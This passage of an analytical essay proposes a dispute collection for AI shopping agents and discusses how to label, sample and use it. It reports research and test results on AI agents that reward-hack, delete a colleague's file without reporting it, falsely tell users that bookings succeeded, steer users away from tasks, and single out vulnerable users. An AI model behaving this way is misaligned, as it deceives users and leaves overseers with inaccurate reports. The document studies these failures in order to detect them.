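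| Action | The order for a $280 non-refundable ticket, the fare page as the agent received it, the agent's log, and its message calling the ticket refundable |
| Agent version | The product, the model and its version, and the instructions and safeguards in force that day |
| Claim | Her own words to the bank six weeks later, and the code the bank chose, Visa's 13.7 |
| Outcome | The bank refused a refund because the airline had disclosed its conditions, so she lost $280 |

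The version field has to record the model's name and how the company changed the system's design and safeguards after release. Sidhu and colleagues point out that investigators need to know about these changes.

Two reviewers would judge each case separately. They would first read the instruction, permission and action, and decide whether the agent broke the instruction, exceeded its permission or deceived the user. They would then read the claim in case it pointed to something they had missed. They would never see how the claim was decided, because a refusal may mean only that the merchant did nothing wrong. The administrator should also hide the agent's name so that its reputation cannot influence them.

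In the ticket case, both reviewers would see that the order broke the instruction, but they might disagree about deception. Suppose the fare page showed the refund conditions only in a section the agent had to open. One reviewer calls the agent's message deceptive, and the other thinks the agent may never have seen the conditions. A third reviewer checks the log and finds that the agent did open the section, so the final label is "broke a checkable instruction and deceived the user", even though the bank rejected the user's claim.

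Sidhu and colleagues describe an existing classification that labels each suspected cause of an AI failure as "known" or "potential", and the collection could use the same labels.

The administrator would also draw a random sample of undisputed purchases. If the user had never cancelled her trip, her ticket could have entered the collection only through this sample, with no claim attached. Each record should state whether it came from a dispute, a complaint to the provider or the random sample, so that nobody calculates an error rate from the disputes alone.

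The published collection should include a measure of how well its reviewers agree, Cohen's kappa. Suppose two reviewers each find 50 errors in 10,000 undisputed purchases, with 30 of them in common. They agree on 9,960 purchases, or 99.6%, mostly because both accept the thousands of ordinary orders. If each had flagged 50 purchases at random, they would still agree on about 99.0%. Kappa divides the reviewers' improvement over chance by the largest possible improvement, which gives (99.6 − 99.0) / (100 − 99.0), or about 0.6. That is well below the lowest agreement that Wang and colleagues reported.

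AI models could do much of the reading. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) checked AI judges against human reviewers and found them very good at spotting cheating on programming tasks when the case was unambiguous. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) warns that human and AI judges can both be unreliable. It builds detectable ways of cheating into its tasks so that software can recognize when an agent uses one. The administrator could similarly slip artificial purchases with known errors into the reviewers' files and count how many errors the reviewers miss.

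### How much label error each use can tolerate

Some uses of the collection would work with rough labels, while others would need very accurate ones.

| Use | Tolerance for wrong labels |
|---|---|
| Finding new kinds of failure | High. A reader can throw out nine false cases to find one that no tester had imagined. |
| Writing test cases | High, if someone checks and reruns each case before adding it to a test. |
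| Checking automated monitors | Moderate. Wrong labels make a good monitor look worse than it is. |
| Comparing agents | Low, unless the labels are wrong equally often for every agent. |
| Estimating error rates | Very low. Agents' errors are rare, so a few false ones can double the estimate. |
| Training agents | Very low. The agent may learn the wrong lesson and apply it to every user. |

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of real errors and wrongly flags 1% of correct purchases. If a tenth of the cases that reviewers labeled as errors are actually correct purchases, the monitor will appear to catch only about 81% of errors. A developer might then replace it with a worse monitor that makes the same mistakes as the reviewers.

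Publishing every case would make the tests less useful, because developers often train models on text from the internet. The security startup Gray Swan keeps its test questions private for this reason. The maintainers of a dispute collection could publish some cases as examples and hold back the rest.

### Do agents that cheat in tests draw more complaints?

If agents that did worse in tests also drew more complaints, companies could use tests to predict complaints before releasing an agent. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the startup Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026, provides test results for such a comparison. It measures reward hacking, in which an agent takes a shortcut to get credit for a task instead of doing what the task was meant to achieve. On average over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen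 in 18.6%.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports a 62.8% cheating rate for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. As an example of cheating, he describes an agent that was supposed to free up space on a shared system. It deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, presents such cheating as a warning about higher-stakes settings. Anthropic research from August, mentioned in the Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026), gives this view some support. In that research, models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously in other ways. But deleting a colleague's file is quite different from buying the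 wrong ticket, and there seem to be no public data on complaints broken down by model for comparison.

Even with such data, the comparison would be difficult. If only five of the tested models powered shopping agents, the correlation between cheating and disputes would have to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. The models would also serve different users and shops, which could itself affect dispute rates.

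Agents that hide their failures may draw fewer complaints, so a low correlation would not show that the tests were useless. It would be fairer to compare the test results with errors found in a random sample of purchases. Gray Swan's separate test for dark patterns, tricks that push people into choices they would not otherwise make, may be closer to shopping. Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 30.7% on that test, where a lower score is presumably better.

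### Training agents to avoid complaints

An agent's provider might want to train on complaints as well as study them. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the agent's behavior, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. If the score falls whenever a user complains, the agent can raise it by buying the right ticket, but also by hiding that the ticket is wrong or by flattering the user until she no longer minds. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, an essay by the makers of the public complaint collection, argues that training already leads agents to seek apparent success over real success.

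An early experiment produced this kind of deception in a booking assistant. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The booking tool always failed. The users couldn't see this, and they tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted it. Within a few rounds of training, the assistant learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

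The team then had a second AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the assistant from learning to lie about the booking, but the assistant began to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A shopping agent trained this way might receive few complaints because it avoided difficult purchases.

In a simulated therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from their background information and behaved normally with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no change. An agent that remembers its users could similarly learn which ones never check their card statements, and a random sample of purchases might include few of theirs.

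These experiments show that a model can learn to lie about a booking without anyone intending it. They used simulated users and models far weaker than current ones, so they can't establish how often a modern agent would lie this way.

Meta later trained a chatbot on feedback from real users, with milder effects. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, built a model that predicted whether a user would react to a message with a heart, then rewarded the chatbot for messages likely to get one. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the most strongly trained version received 28% more hearts than the original, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, because people often put hearts on friendly farewells.

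The model that predicted hearts was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. Complaints would have the same weakness whenever users could not check what an agent told them.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that chatbot users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question but did react to the final answer. A model that predicted thumbs-ups therefore scored long answers above clarifying questions. The developers decided against training directly on these predictions, but they still use them to help rank sample answers. The same bias could be a problem for an agent buying a water filter, because asking which refrigerator the user owns may be the best way to avoid an error.

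Developers could make the signal harder to game by predicting several kinds of user behavior over different periods, as *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) does. If an agent received praise on the day of purchase but many returns a month later, the developer would see that something was wrong. This method would not catch errors that users never discover.

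### Keeping complaints for evaluation

A provider could keep complaints out of training and use them only to evaluate finished agents. The agents would then receive no direct reward for avoiding complaints. But if the provider tests several versions and releases the one with the fewest complaints, it still favors versions that hide their errors.

Suppose version A, like the agent in the earlier invented example, makes 5,000 errors in a million purchases, and users dispute 200 of them. Version B makes 6,000 errors, but because its messages are reassuring, users notice only 1,200 and dispute 120. A provider that compared disputes would release version B, even though it makes 20% more errors, and might then build the next version from it.

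Han and colleagues at Meta have proposed a similar selection step. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts that ten earlier versions had received. They suggest using the predicted score to block the release of less popular versions. They would combine it with separate checks of accuracy, helpfulness and safety, because the score alone would give too much weight to a cheerful tone.

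Choosing between finished versions applies much less pressure than training does, since a provider might compare a handful of versions while training adjusts a model over thousands of steps. The pressure grows with the number of versions. If complaint rates follow a bell curve, the lowest of four will average about one standard deviation below the mean, and the lowest of 100 about two and a half. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the same effect when developers choose among a model's sample answers. The more samples they compare, the further the choice shifts toward whatever the scoring system overrates.

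A safer approach is to choose versions by the errors that reviewers find in random samples of purchases, and use complaints mainly to discover new kinds of failure. This would be expensive, because reviewers would need to check about 86,000 purchases from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between A and B. Complaint counts cost almost nothing, so a provider would be tempted to rely on them instead.

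A provider that did both could also compare disputes with the errors reviewers found. Users dispute 4% of version A's errors but only 2% of version B's. A drop like that between releases would give the provider reason to check whether the agent's messages falsely reassure users.

Training on the reviewers' labels would be less dangerous than training on complaints, because a hidden error would count against the agent whenever a reviewer found it. The agent might still learn to mislead the reviewers, so they should base their decisions on the saved fare page and the airline's order, which the agent did not write, and check the agent's account of the purchase against those records.
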